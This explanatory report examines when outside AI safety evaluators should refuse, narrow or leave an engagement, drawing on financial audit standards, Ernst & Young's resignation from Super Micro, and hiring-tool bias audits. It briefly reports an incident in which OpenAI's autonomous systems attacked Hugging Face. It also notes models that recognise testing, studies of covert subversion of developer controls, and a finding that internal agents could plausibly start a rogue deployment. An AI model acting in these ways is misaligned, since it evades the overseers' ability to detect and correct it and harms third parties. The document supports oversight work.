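# When external AI evaluators should refuse, limit or walk away from an engagement

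## What an external evaluation is and what the evaluator has to decide

In an external evaluation, an organisation outside a company tests an AI system that the company developed or deploys, or reviews the company's claims about the system's safety. The company is the client, whether or not it pays. Each piece of work is an engagement, with its own contract, scope, access and deadline. Clients usually draft the contracts, and they hold most of what an evaluator needs: the model, the records of its training, and the staff who know where it has gone wrong before. An evaluator therefore needs permission from the company it is about to judge, and has to decide what to do when that permission is too narrow.

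### Who evaluates, and for whom

Several of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits. METR assesses frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and says it takes no funding from the companies that build them, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Large commercial firms have also begun to enter the field. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, leads a partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for a range of clients.

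Governments also test models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Center assesses the models' capabilities and security before the public can use them.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledged in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations could do this kind of work rigorously and securely. This scarcity gives a competent evaluator some bargaining power, though a client that dislikes its terms may still find someone less demanding.

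Most public agreements involve developers, but a deployer can be a client too. A bank might commission a test of its customer service chatbot, or a hospital might commission a test of software that sorts referrals. Such a client often rents the model from a developer and doesn't have its internal parameters or training records, so it may be unable to grant the access an evaluator wants even when it is willing. It may also want to know different things than a developer does. A buyer of coding software, for example, needs to know how often a model introduces software vulnerabilities and how much its answers vary from prompt to prompt. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many existing evaluations concentrate on performance and omit such matters.

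Clients also differ in why they want an outside evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of work. In confirmation, the evaluator checks the company's own tests and reasoning. In robustness work, it applies methods of its own choosing. In supplementation, it contributes expertise or extra staff to the company's internal team. An evaluator doing supplementary work may never judge a safety claim, and people who read a press release mentioning "external experts" may not be able to tell. The evaluator therefore needs to settle which job it is taking before it lets the client use its name.

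### What each form of engagement yields

The oldest arrangement is pre-deployment testing through an interface. Shortly before release, the client lets the evaluator send prompts and tasks to a finished or nearly finished model. The evaluator scores the answers, or tries to break the model's safeguards with techniques a malicious user might use. The results are good evidence of what the model can do but weaker evidence of what it cannot do, because a failed task may only mean that the evaluator had too little time or prompted the model badly.

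Interface testing also misses anything that happens before the final version exists. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three gaps. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. Apollo's main example is an incident in the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo argues that the behaviour arose much earlier in development and that tests of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was seeking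 embedded work at the time, but the point about timing holds regardless.

In a second form of engagement, the evaluator reviews the argument in a risk report, a document that some developers write to set out how dangerous they believe their models are and why. Reviewers' access to material beyond the report varies a good deal. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report had five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A review can also lead the developer to change the report. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version along lines that the two had already discussed.

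Other reviews rest on much less evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal report alone and described their review as "relatively lightweight". A reviewer in that position can spot a weak inference or an unstated assumption, but cannot find an incident that the company left out or never noticed.

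METR had much more information when it reviewed another section of the same August 2026 report, including a private version and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of access. Still, whether a company had passed a threshold by a given date depends largely on internal facts, and someone who had read only the report would struggle to contest the company's answer.

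In an embedded evaluation, the evaluator's staff work inside the company, with access to internal systems and employees, and study the company as much as the model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

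In practice the label covers very different amounts of access. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people work within OpenAI for four months on four questions:

- whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls;
- whether evaluations can provoke subversion;
- whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally;
- whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

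Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot with a narrower subject, the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's staff can see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. But Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has yet another role, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, Goodfire's role is closer to supplementation than to a check on the company.

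Some evaluations fall between testing a finished product and embedding evaluators in a company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, to assess the risks from AI agents that the companies use themselves. This was months before any company had promised to embed evaluators.

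### Three decisions and two errors

An evaluator offered a contract can refuse it. It can limit the engagement by accepting the work but claiming less at the end. Or it can sign and then walk away before the work is complete.

Suppose a developer offers five days of interface access to a finished model and wants a public statement that the model is safe for the company's own staff to use. Five days of prompting cannot support that statement, because whether the model is safe for staff to use depends on internal monitoring that the evaluator will never see. A restriction that keeps the evaluator from evidence it needs is called a scope limitation. The evaluator might turn the job down, or agree to report only which dangerous tasks the model completed in five days and say nothing about internal use. If the evaluator signs on those terms and the developer then cuts the five days to two, or insists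 on the original statement, the evaluator has to consider leaving.

An evaluator can limit an engagement in several ways. It can narrow the question at the outset, as in the example. It can give a qualified conclusion, which holds except for a stated matter the evaluator could not establish. If the evidence is too thin for any conclusion, it can issue a disclaimer stating that it reaches none. Existing agreements already involve a good deal of limiting. Jurkovic and colleagues state the narrow basis of their review at the top. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access as the pilot proceeds, and has committed to publishing what it asks for, what OpenAI declines and how that affects its conclusions.

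Walking away from an engagement is harder than refusing it at the start, because by the time the evaluator leaves, it has usually seen confidential material and accepted duties about it, and the client may already have announced the engagement. People can continue to be reassured by the evaluator's association with the client after its staff have left.

All these decisions involve a balance between two opposing errors. One is false assurance, which is confidence in a system's safety that an evaluation creates but its evidence does not support. This can happen even when every sentence in the report is true. A careful evaluator may write that it found no dangerous behaviour in a week of testing, and a customer or legislator may take this to mean that an independent body has cleared the model. More access lowers the risk but does not remove it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra,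 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature because there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. On this view, even an evaluator working inside the client's office could be certifying something nobody knows how to measure.

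Refusing a flawed engagement can also be a mistake, because the evaluator gives up whatever it would have found, and the client's own account may then be the only one. In autumn 2026, METR assessed Anthropic under a contract that let the company redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers have to take a good part of the reasoning on trust. But METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say how far they depended on the missing evidence. Its finding that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's model development then raised concern across the field and prompted calls for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If METR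 had refused any contract with a redaction right, outsiders would probably have learned much less.

Accepting a restricted engagement is not always better than refusing it. METR's readers could discount its findings because they knew what kind of evidence was absent. If a contract forbids the evaluator to mention its restrictions, readers cannot make that adjustment, and the missing evidence is far more likely to mislead them. Limiting an engagement protects against false assurance only if the people who rely on the conclusion know the limits.

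### How the terms became a public dispute in 2026

Few people outside the field were interested in the terms of these contracts until the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. NPR reports that Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access" to internal systems.

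*Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of TechCrunch's reporting, describes evaluators who welcomed Anthropic and OpenAI's idea of bringing them in but could not tell whether they would be independent watchdogs or suppliers working on the companies' terms. At first, neither company told reporters which evaluators it would admit, when, what they could access, or what they could make public.

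On 18 September Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Anthropic pays Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. The same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for editorial control, protection against retaliation and access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees. They also pointed to AEF-1, the Forum's standard of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations, as an example of terms companies and evaluators could adopt.

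The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the rest.

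The first agreements came soon after. Anthropic said on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept a right to require some redactions (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

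Critics said OpenAI's programme was much narrower than Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy the Accord while falling short of what Altman promised. His view is plausible, given how little the Accord specifies.

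These promises are voluntary. Mascellino reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump described it to reporters as morally binding. Companies may also choose whether to join the White House's separate scheme for vetting models before release, and in August officials said they had no plans to publish its framework (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). AEF-1 binds only those who adopt it. But a signed contract binds both sides, so an evaluator that wants particular access, enough time or the freedom to describe its own limits has to get these into the contract before the work begins.

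## How financial auditors decline, qualify and resign

Financial auditors have faced these decisions for far longer than AI evaluators, and their profession has written rules for them. An auditor examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of significant error. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, yet the company usually hires the auditor and holds most of the evidence, much as an AI developer does. Many countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), and national regulators publish their own editions. ISQM 1 covers how an audit firm chooses its clients, ISA 210 the terms on which it agrees to an audit, and ISA 705 what it does when it cannot give a clean opinion.

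### Deciding whether to accept

An audit firm first assesses the client's character and its own competence. *ISQM (UK) 1*, published by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, requires the firm to have enough information about the client's integrity and ethical values to justify taking it on. The firm can ask the client's previous auditors, bankers, lawyers and industry peers, and search databases. The client's reasons for replacing its last auditor are also relevant, since a company that has fallen out with one auditor may be looking for a more compliant one.

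The firm must also be able to do the work properly. It needs people with the right skills, enough time before the deadline, and access to the information and to the staff who can explain it. The firm's finances must not distort the decision. A generous fee does not justify working for a client without integrity, and a very low fee may leave the firm unable to do the job to standard. The firm also needs a policy for when it learns something after accepting that would have made it decline.

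ISA 210 then sets out what the client must agree to. The Irish regulator's edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 210* (2026), applies to audits of financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It sets two preconditions for any audit. First, the client must prepare its accounts under an acceptable framework, meaning a recognised set of accounting rules, because otherwise the auditor has no suitable criteria for judging them. Second, management must accept its responsibilities, which include giving the auditor all the relevant information it knows of, anything further the auditor asks for, and unrestricted access to staff. If management will not agree, the auditor must decline the audit unless the law requires the auditor to accept it.

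The rule on scope limitations applies the same idea to the contract. If management proposes terms that restrict the auditor's work, and the auditor believes the restriction will lead to a disclaimer, the auditor must not accept the job as an audit, again unless the law requires it. This prevents a client from obtaining something called an audit on terms that make an audit opinion impossible. The rule does not forbid a restriction that would lead only to a qualified opinion, and it leaves the auditor free to take on lesser work under another name.

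ISA 210 also covers countries where the law dictates the wording of the auditor's report. If that wording might mislead readers about how much assurance they are getting, the auditor must consider whether an added explanation would prevent the misunderstanding. If it would not, the auditor must refuse the engagement, unless the law requires them to accept it.

A client may also try to change the terms partway through an audit. In IAASA's example, an auditor cannot obtain enough evidence about receivables, the money that customers owe the company. The company asks the auditor to convert the audit into a review, which offers less assurance, to avoid a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. The auditor must not agree, because this is not a reasonable justification for the change. If management will not let the original audit continue either, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows and determine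 whether it has a duty to tell the board, the owners or a regulator what happened.

A client may have a legitimate reason to change an audit to a smaller job, such as having misunderstood what an audit was. The report on the smaller job then normally doesn't mention the abandoned audit, to avoid confusing readers. This works only because the auditor has already rejected changes meant to hide a problem. An AI evaluator that left out the original evaluation without first checking why the client wanted the change could help the client hide that it had once agreed to a more demanding one.

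### When management blocks evidence

Auditors fail to obtain evidence for many innocent reasons. A fire may destroy the records, or the company may appoint the auditor too late to watch the annual stock count. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, a blocked procedure is not even a scope limitation if the auditor can get sufficient evidence another way. When management itself imposes a limit after the audit has begun, and the auditor thinks it will probably have to qualify or disclaim its opinion as a result, it follows a set order:

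1. It asks management to remove the limit.
2. If management refuses, it tells the people who oversee management, usually the board or its audit committee, and looks for alternative ways to get the evidence.
3. If there are none, it judges how much the missing evidence could matter, and then qualifies its opinion, withdraws or disclaims.

The outcome of the last step depends on whether an error is material and whether it is pervasive. An error is material if it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. It is pervasive if the auditor judges that its effects spread beyond particular items in the accounts, that its effects are confined to particular items but those items make up a substantial proportion of the accounts, or that its effects concern disclosures readers need in order to understand the accounts at all. The Irish regulator, IAASA, kept this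 definition in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026). When evidence is missing, the auditor applies both tests to the errors that might exist.

| What the auditor knows | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The evidence is too thin to tell | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer, or withdrawal if management imposed the limit |

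An adverse opinion means that the accounts are wrong, whereas a disclaimer means that the auditor cannot tell.

Suppose a manufacturer stops its auditor from watching the stock count at one warehouse. The auditor asks management to reconsider and then goes to the board. Meanwhile, it tries to establish the stock level from delivery records and later sales. If that fails and the warehouse holds a modest share of the company's assets, the possible error is material but contained, and the auditor qualifies its opinion. If the warehouse holds most of the company's assets, an error could affect everything from reported profit to whether the company appears solvent, and the auditor should withdraw if it can. ISA 705 sets no percentage that separates the two cases, so two competent auditors could disagree about a warehouse in between.

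When management has caused a pervasive gap, the auditor should withdraw, and should issue a disclaimer only if leaving is impractical or illegal. If the obstruction comes when the audit is nearly finished, the auditor may instead complete what it can, issue a disclaimer that explains the restriction, and then withdraw. This is better for readers because they get a written explanation of why the auditor left.

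IAASB also prescribes how auditors word a qualified opinion. If the auditor lacks evidence, the opinion must use the phrase "except for the possible effects of" the matter in question, and the report must explain why the auditor couldn't get the evidence. "Subject to" is not allowed because it is too weak. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole cannot give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, and normally cannot include the usual discussion of the matters that most occupied the audit, because either could make the accounts look more credible than the evidence warrants. The auditor must still describe any other problems it knows of that would have affected its opinion.

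### How a resignation becomes public

An auditor that withdraws under ISA 705 must first tell the board about any errors it has found that would have changed its opinion. Whether anyone else hears about them depends on national law. In Ireland a limited company's auditor must make a statement on leaving office and notify the regulator. In Australia company officers have a statutory duty to give the auditor access to the books. The AUASB's *ASA 210* warns that if management restricts that access, it may breach this duty, and the auditor may then have to report the company to the regulator.

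The United States relies on public disclosure when an auditor leaves a listed company. Whether the auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must report the change to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days, under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K. The SEC's Regulation S-K requires the company to state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether the auditor's reports for the past two years included an adverse, qualified or disclaimed opinion. The company must also describe any serious disagreements with the auditor over accounting or the scope of the audit. It must disclose certain warnings from the auditor too, for example that the company lacks the internal controls needed for reliable accounts, or that the auditor can no longer rely on what management tells it.

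Since the company writes this account, the rules let the former auditor respond. The company must show the auditor the filing and ask for a letter to the SEC saying whether the auditor agrees with the filing and, if not, where they disagree. The company then files the letter publicly. The company therefore cannot hide the departure or be the only one to describe it, although the auditor may write a very short letter.

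American auditors of listed companies follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, not the ISAs. They also have less room to compromise, because the SEC generally does not accept accounts on which the auditor has qualified or disclaimed its opinion for lack of evidence. An unresolved restriction therefore tends to lead the auditor to resign.

### Ernst & Young and Super Micro

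In 2024 Ernst & Young (EY) was doing its first audit of Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers for AI data centres. Super Micro had paid $17.5 million in 2020 to settle an SEC investigation into its accounting, without admitting or denying the allegations, Capital Brief notes. According to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*, EY raised concerns in July 2024 about transparency and internal control over financial reporting, among other matters. The board responded by forming a special committee to investigate. The committee gave EY its interim findings on 2 October, TipRanks reports, but EY was evidently not reassured.

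EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor on 24 October, partway through the audit. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* quotes the resignation letter, in which EY wrote that newly received information had left it unable to rely on representations from management or the audit committee. EY was also "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management" and had concluded that it could no longer do the audit in line with the law or its professional obligations.

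Much of this severe language is a legal formula, taken almost word for word from Regulation S-K's list of warnings that a company must disclose. But the regulation covers only management's representations, and EY added the audit committee's. This matters because an auditor in dispute with management is supposed to take the problem to the people who oversee management, and once EY distrusted them too, it had nobody left in the company to appeal to.

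Super Micro published EY's resignation on 30 October, the last day the four-day rule allowed, and said it disagreed with the decision. Its shares fell 33 per cent that day. Moomoo's *Super Micro Computer* (2024), a summary of the filing, records that EY had warned of problems with governance, transparency and internal control that could delay the filing of the annual report. EY's stated reasons concerned whom it could believe and how well the company was run, and did not include a particular false figure.

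Over the next four months the company appeared largely vindicated. It appointed BDO as its new auditor in November. On 2 December it announced that the special committee had found no evidence of misconduct by management or the board (Supermicro, 2024). The committee, which had worked with outside lawyers and forensic accountants, also concluded that the facts did not support what EY had written in its letter. The shares rose more than 20 per cent that morning, according to ABC News' *Super Micro's shares jump after server maker says review finds no evidence*.

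The committee that ran the same review also recommended new financial and legal leadership, according to Wollman and Ford (2024) in *Super Micro finds no evidence of fraud; will replace CFO*. It examined the company's rehiring of nine people after the earlier accounting scandal. Data Center Dynamics reports that the committee called the rehiring a reasonable business judgment but acknowledged lapses.

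On 25 February 2025 Supermicro (2025) filed its overdue accounts and said it did not have to restate any earlier ones. BDO gave a clean opinion on the accounts for the year whose audit EY had left unfinished, but an adverse opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting. EY had raised concerns about those controls the previous July.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with illegally diverting billions of dollars' worth of servers to China. Liaw left the board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). The company said the indictment named neither Super Micro nor its chief executive, according to Fortune (2026). Super Micro later dismissed several employees and maintained that senior management had known nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro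 fires several employees following investigation*.

The charges do not prove that EY was right, since an indictment is an accusation and smuggling servers would not in itself make a company's accounts false. But they do make it harder to treat the special committee's conclusions about the company's conduct as final, because export controls were among the subjects it had examined. EY had also questioned the independence of the board that set up the committee.

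Everything that has come out since the resignation indicates that the accounts were not false, but dismissing the resignation after the committee's report would also have been a mistake, because BDO then confirmed weak controls. A resignation is strong evidence that an auditor could not get information it was willing to trust. It is much weaker evidence of why, because an auditor also has its own liability and reputation to protect and may leave when it merely suspects a problem. AI evaluators should expect outsiders to read too much into their departures in the same way, and stating precisely what they could not establish would reduce the damage.

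### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The law already requires some technology companies to undergo audits unrelated to their accounts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children.

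Article 37 of the Act gives the auditor rights that an AI evaluator normally has to negotiate. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer the auditor's questions, and not obstruct or unduly influence the audit. The Act also has its own independence rules on matters such as fees and other services to the company. The auditor's overall opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Under rules that the European Commission adopted in 2023, the auditor reaches a separate conclusion on each duty, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

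If the auditor cannot examine something or reach an opinion, its report must explain the circumstances and the reasons. If the report is less than fully positive, the company has a month after receiving it to set out what it will do about the recommendations or justify not following them. The company sends the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator, and publishes a version within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but must give the regulators its reasons. Redaction is less dangerous here than in a private AI evaluation because an authority with the power to act still sees the full text.

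The Act gives much less guidance on what counts as a good result. It requires companies to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, but no established rules comparable to accounting standards define when a video platform has done enough to protect teenagers. The Commission's rules require the company to give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor then has to decide whether to accept benchmarks designed by the company it is judging. Companies can therefore be legally required to undergo audits for years before anyone settles the criteria.

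### How far the comparison holds

AI evaluators face a more severe form of this problem. An auditor can accept an audit only if there are suitable criteria, which IAASA describes as benchmarks that allow reasonably consistent measurement. Some questions about AI models come close to meeting that test. For example, two evaluators given the same hacking tasks, tools and time limit should get similar results. But if Cotra is right that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, an evaluator that followed ISA 210 literally would have to refuse any request to certify that it wouldn't.

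That would be the right answer to a request for certification, but a poor reason to refuse all work on the question. Accountants also do a more limited job, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out specified checks and report what they found without giving an overall opinion. Much AI evaluation is closer to this than to an audit. The evaluator in the earlier example, who reports which dangerous tasks a model completed in five days, is doing something very similar, and calling it an audit would lead readers to expect much more.

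The distinction between material and pervasive gaps carries over better to AI evaluation. An evaluator can ask whether missing evidence affects one finding or undermines the whole conclusion. If a client withholds the results of one cybersecurity test, the evaluator may still be able to report on biological risks. If the client has chosen which conversations the evaluator may read in a study of how its staff use the model, every result is suspect. The distinction is less precise than in auditing, though, because a safety case has no equivalent of the totals against which an auditor can weigh a doubtful item. An evaluator might reasonably treat a small gap as pervasive if it concerns the one safeguard on which the rest of the argument depends.

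Financial auditors also have more leverage when they refuse. A listed company needs audited accounts, so if it loses its auditor it must find another, and file late if it can't do so in time. Super Micro, for example, could not choose to go without an audit that year. Most AI developers can still release a model with no external evaluation, and the White House Accord is voluntary. The only consequence of an evaluator's refusal may therefore be some publicity for the client, and a confidentiality clause covering the negotiations could prevent even that. But no law compels an AI evaluator to accept a hopeless engagement, so it can seldom use the exception that ISA 210 makes for auditors who are legally required to accept one.

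Auditors and AI evaluators differ most in what happens when they resign. EY's resignation had such an effect because the law forced Super Micro to announce it within days and to ask EY for a public response. An AI evaluator that resigns usually has no regulator to notify, and its contract may forbid it from telling anyone else why it left. To get what Regulation S-K gives an American auditor, it would need a contract, agreed before work starts, that requires the client to announce a resignation and allows the evaluator to respond publicly.

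## Checking the client, the purpose of the work and the evaluator's own fitness

An evaluator can rule out many bad engagements before anyone drafts a contract. Financial auditors begin with the client's integrity, as ISQM 1 requires, but an honest client may still want work that serves no useful purpose. The IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* addresses this by requiring every engagement to have a "rational purpose". Before accepting, the practitioner considers who will use the report and whether it is likely to reach others, what the client has excluded and why, who chose the criteria, and whether the client intends to use the practitioner's name inappropriately.

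Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *The New Rational Purpose Requirement* reports that assurance firms were wary of pressing clients to widen an unrepresentative scope, mainly because the client could go to a less scrupulous firm. AI evaluators risk losing clients in the same way, and they have fewer rules to cite when they ask for a wider scope.

### Four questions about purpose

An AI evaluator can start by asking which decision the result will inform. It can then design its tests around that decision, such as whether to release a model next month or buy software for a hospital. If the client has already decided, the work may still help with the next decision, but nobody should present it as a reason for the one already made.

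The evaluator also needs to know who will read the result. A safety engineer who learns that a model refused 97 of 100 dangerous requests will ask about the other three, while an investor may consider 97 a very good score.

It helps if the evaluator asks the client to write down the sentence it hopes to publish after the evaluation. Both sides can then check whether the planned tests could support that sentence before either has spent any money.

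Finally, the evaluator should ask whether an unfavourable result could change anything. The client should be able to say what kind of result would delay the release, who has the authority to delay it, and whether there is time to act between the report and the launch. Some companies avoid audits for fear of what they will find. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, told The Markup (*Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?*, 2021) that companies' lawyers worry about losing "plausible deniability" if an audit finds a problem they can't fix. She called this the most common reason she does not get a job. Such companies usually hire nobody, but one under public pressure might hire an evaluator and define the question so narrowly that the answer can't embarrass it.

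Vague answers don't prove bad faith, because the person who contacted the evaluator may work in marketing, or on a safety team with no say over releases. The evaluator can ask to speak to whoever makes the decision. If the client refuses, the evaluator can take that as its answer to the last question.

### What the client hopes to gain

A client that wants to learn about a risk should let the evaluator choose its own questions and report to someone who can act on the answers. The four companies that opened their internal models to METR for its Frontier Risk Report did this to an unusual degree. METR reached a conclusion that no company would have chosen as advertising. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without human knowledge.

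A client with a legal duty needs something narrower. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish the results. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, the audit compares outcomes across racial and gender groups. An auditor can do this competently without learning whether the tool picks good employees. Developers of large AI models have a similar incentive in Europe. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice should document external evaluations in their safety reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

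The evaluator should name the legal test in its conclusion and agree with the client that nobody will paraphrase that conclusion. Harver, a hiring software company, published a summary of its audit under the New York law alongside BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025). Harver wrote that the findings indicate compliance with the audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". But the law requires a company to measure and publish a ratio, and doing so doesn't ensure that its tools are fair or unbiased.

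Some clients want an evaluation to reassure customers or investors. This is a respectable motive, since a customer such as a hospital cannot inspect a model and has to rely on someone else. But these clients want something short and quotable, so the risk of false assurance is high. The evaluator should therefore write the summary itself, put the main limitation in the same sentence as the main finding, and agree in advance on what the client may quote.

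A client may also be looking for someone to replace a critical evaluator. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a conference paper on AI audits, notes that auditors in other fields have been compromised when the company under audit selected, paid or employed them. The new evaluator should ask to see the previous evaluator's report and speak to its staff, and ask the client to waive any confidentiality clause that would stop them from answering frankly. A change of evaluator can have an innocent explanation, such as a new legal requirement. HireVue (2023), another hiring software company, engaged DCI Consulting Group for audits under the New York law two years after publishing a largely favourable review by ORCAA. If the previous evaluator did lose the work because of its findings, the new one should examine those findings first, or refuse the engagement if the client puts them out of scope.

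Finally, the client may want to improve its product. An outside specialist who works with the engineers to find and fix a weakness may do more for safety than one who writes a public report. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work supplementation.

The evaluator should accept such work but call it consulting. The engineers can question the findings and see how the specialist reached them, while a customer sees only a familiar name. If the contract calls the work an independent evaluation, the customer will assume that the specialist was free to reach and publish a damaging verdict. Working for an outside organisation does not make someone an independent judge, and the AI Now Institute classes contracted auditing services as "second-party" audits whether a large consultancy or a nonprofit provides them. A consulting contract should say that the client may not cite the work as evidence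 of safety. The evaluator should also remember that it may later be asked to judge something it helped to build.

Most clients have more than one motive, and a report written for engineers can end up in a press release. The evaluator should therefore design the work for the widest audience that will hear about it.

### Two audits of hiring software

In 2020, two American companies whose software scores job applicants had outsiders check it for bias. HireVue hired ORCAA, and pymetrics hired computer scientists at Northeastern University. Both companies called the work an audit, although the methods had little in common. Kevin Parker, HireVue's former chief executive, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that the field had no shared vocabulary.

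The two audits did use the same legal benchmark, the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines. Under this rule, a group counts as disadvantaged if its pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. If 75 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women pass, the ratio is 0.93 and the test meets the rule.

**Who set the question.** ORCAA examined one use of HireVue's software, its ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), HireVue picked the case after ORCAA urged it to choose a "challenging" one. HireVue's chief data scientist told The Markup that the company had been open to a broader audit but that ORCAA had asked for a single case. ORCAA then interviewed HireVue's staff, a customer and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates about how the software might fail them.

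The Northeastern team tested pymetrics' existing claim that all its deployed models met the four-fifths rule. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that they agreed beforehand not to question the rule, how pymetrics measured compliance with it, or the choice of racial and gender categories. They also agreed not to test combinations such as Black men or Asian women. Within those limits, they chose five questions, including whether a dishonest customer could trick the system into producing a biased model, and did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* between authority over an evaluation's rules and authority over the tasks within them. By that distinction, pymetrics kept much of the authority over the rules but gave up authority over the tasks.

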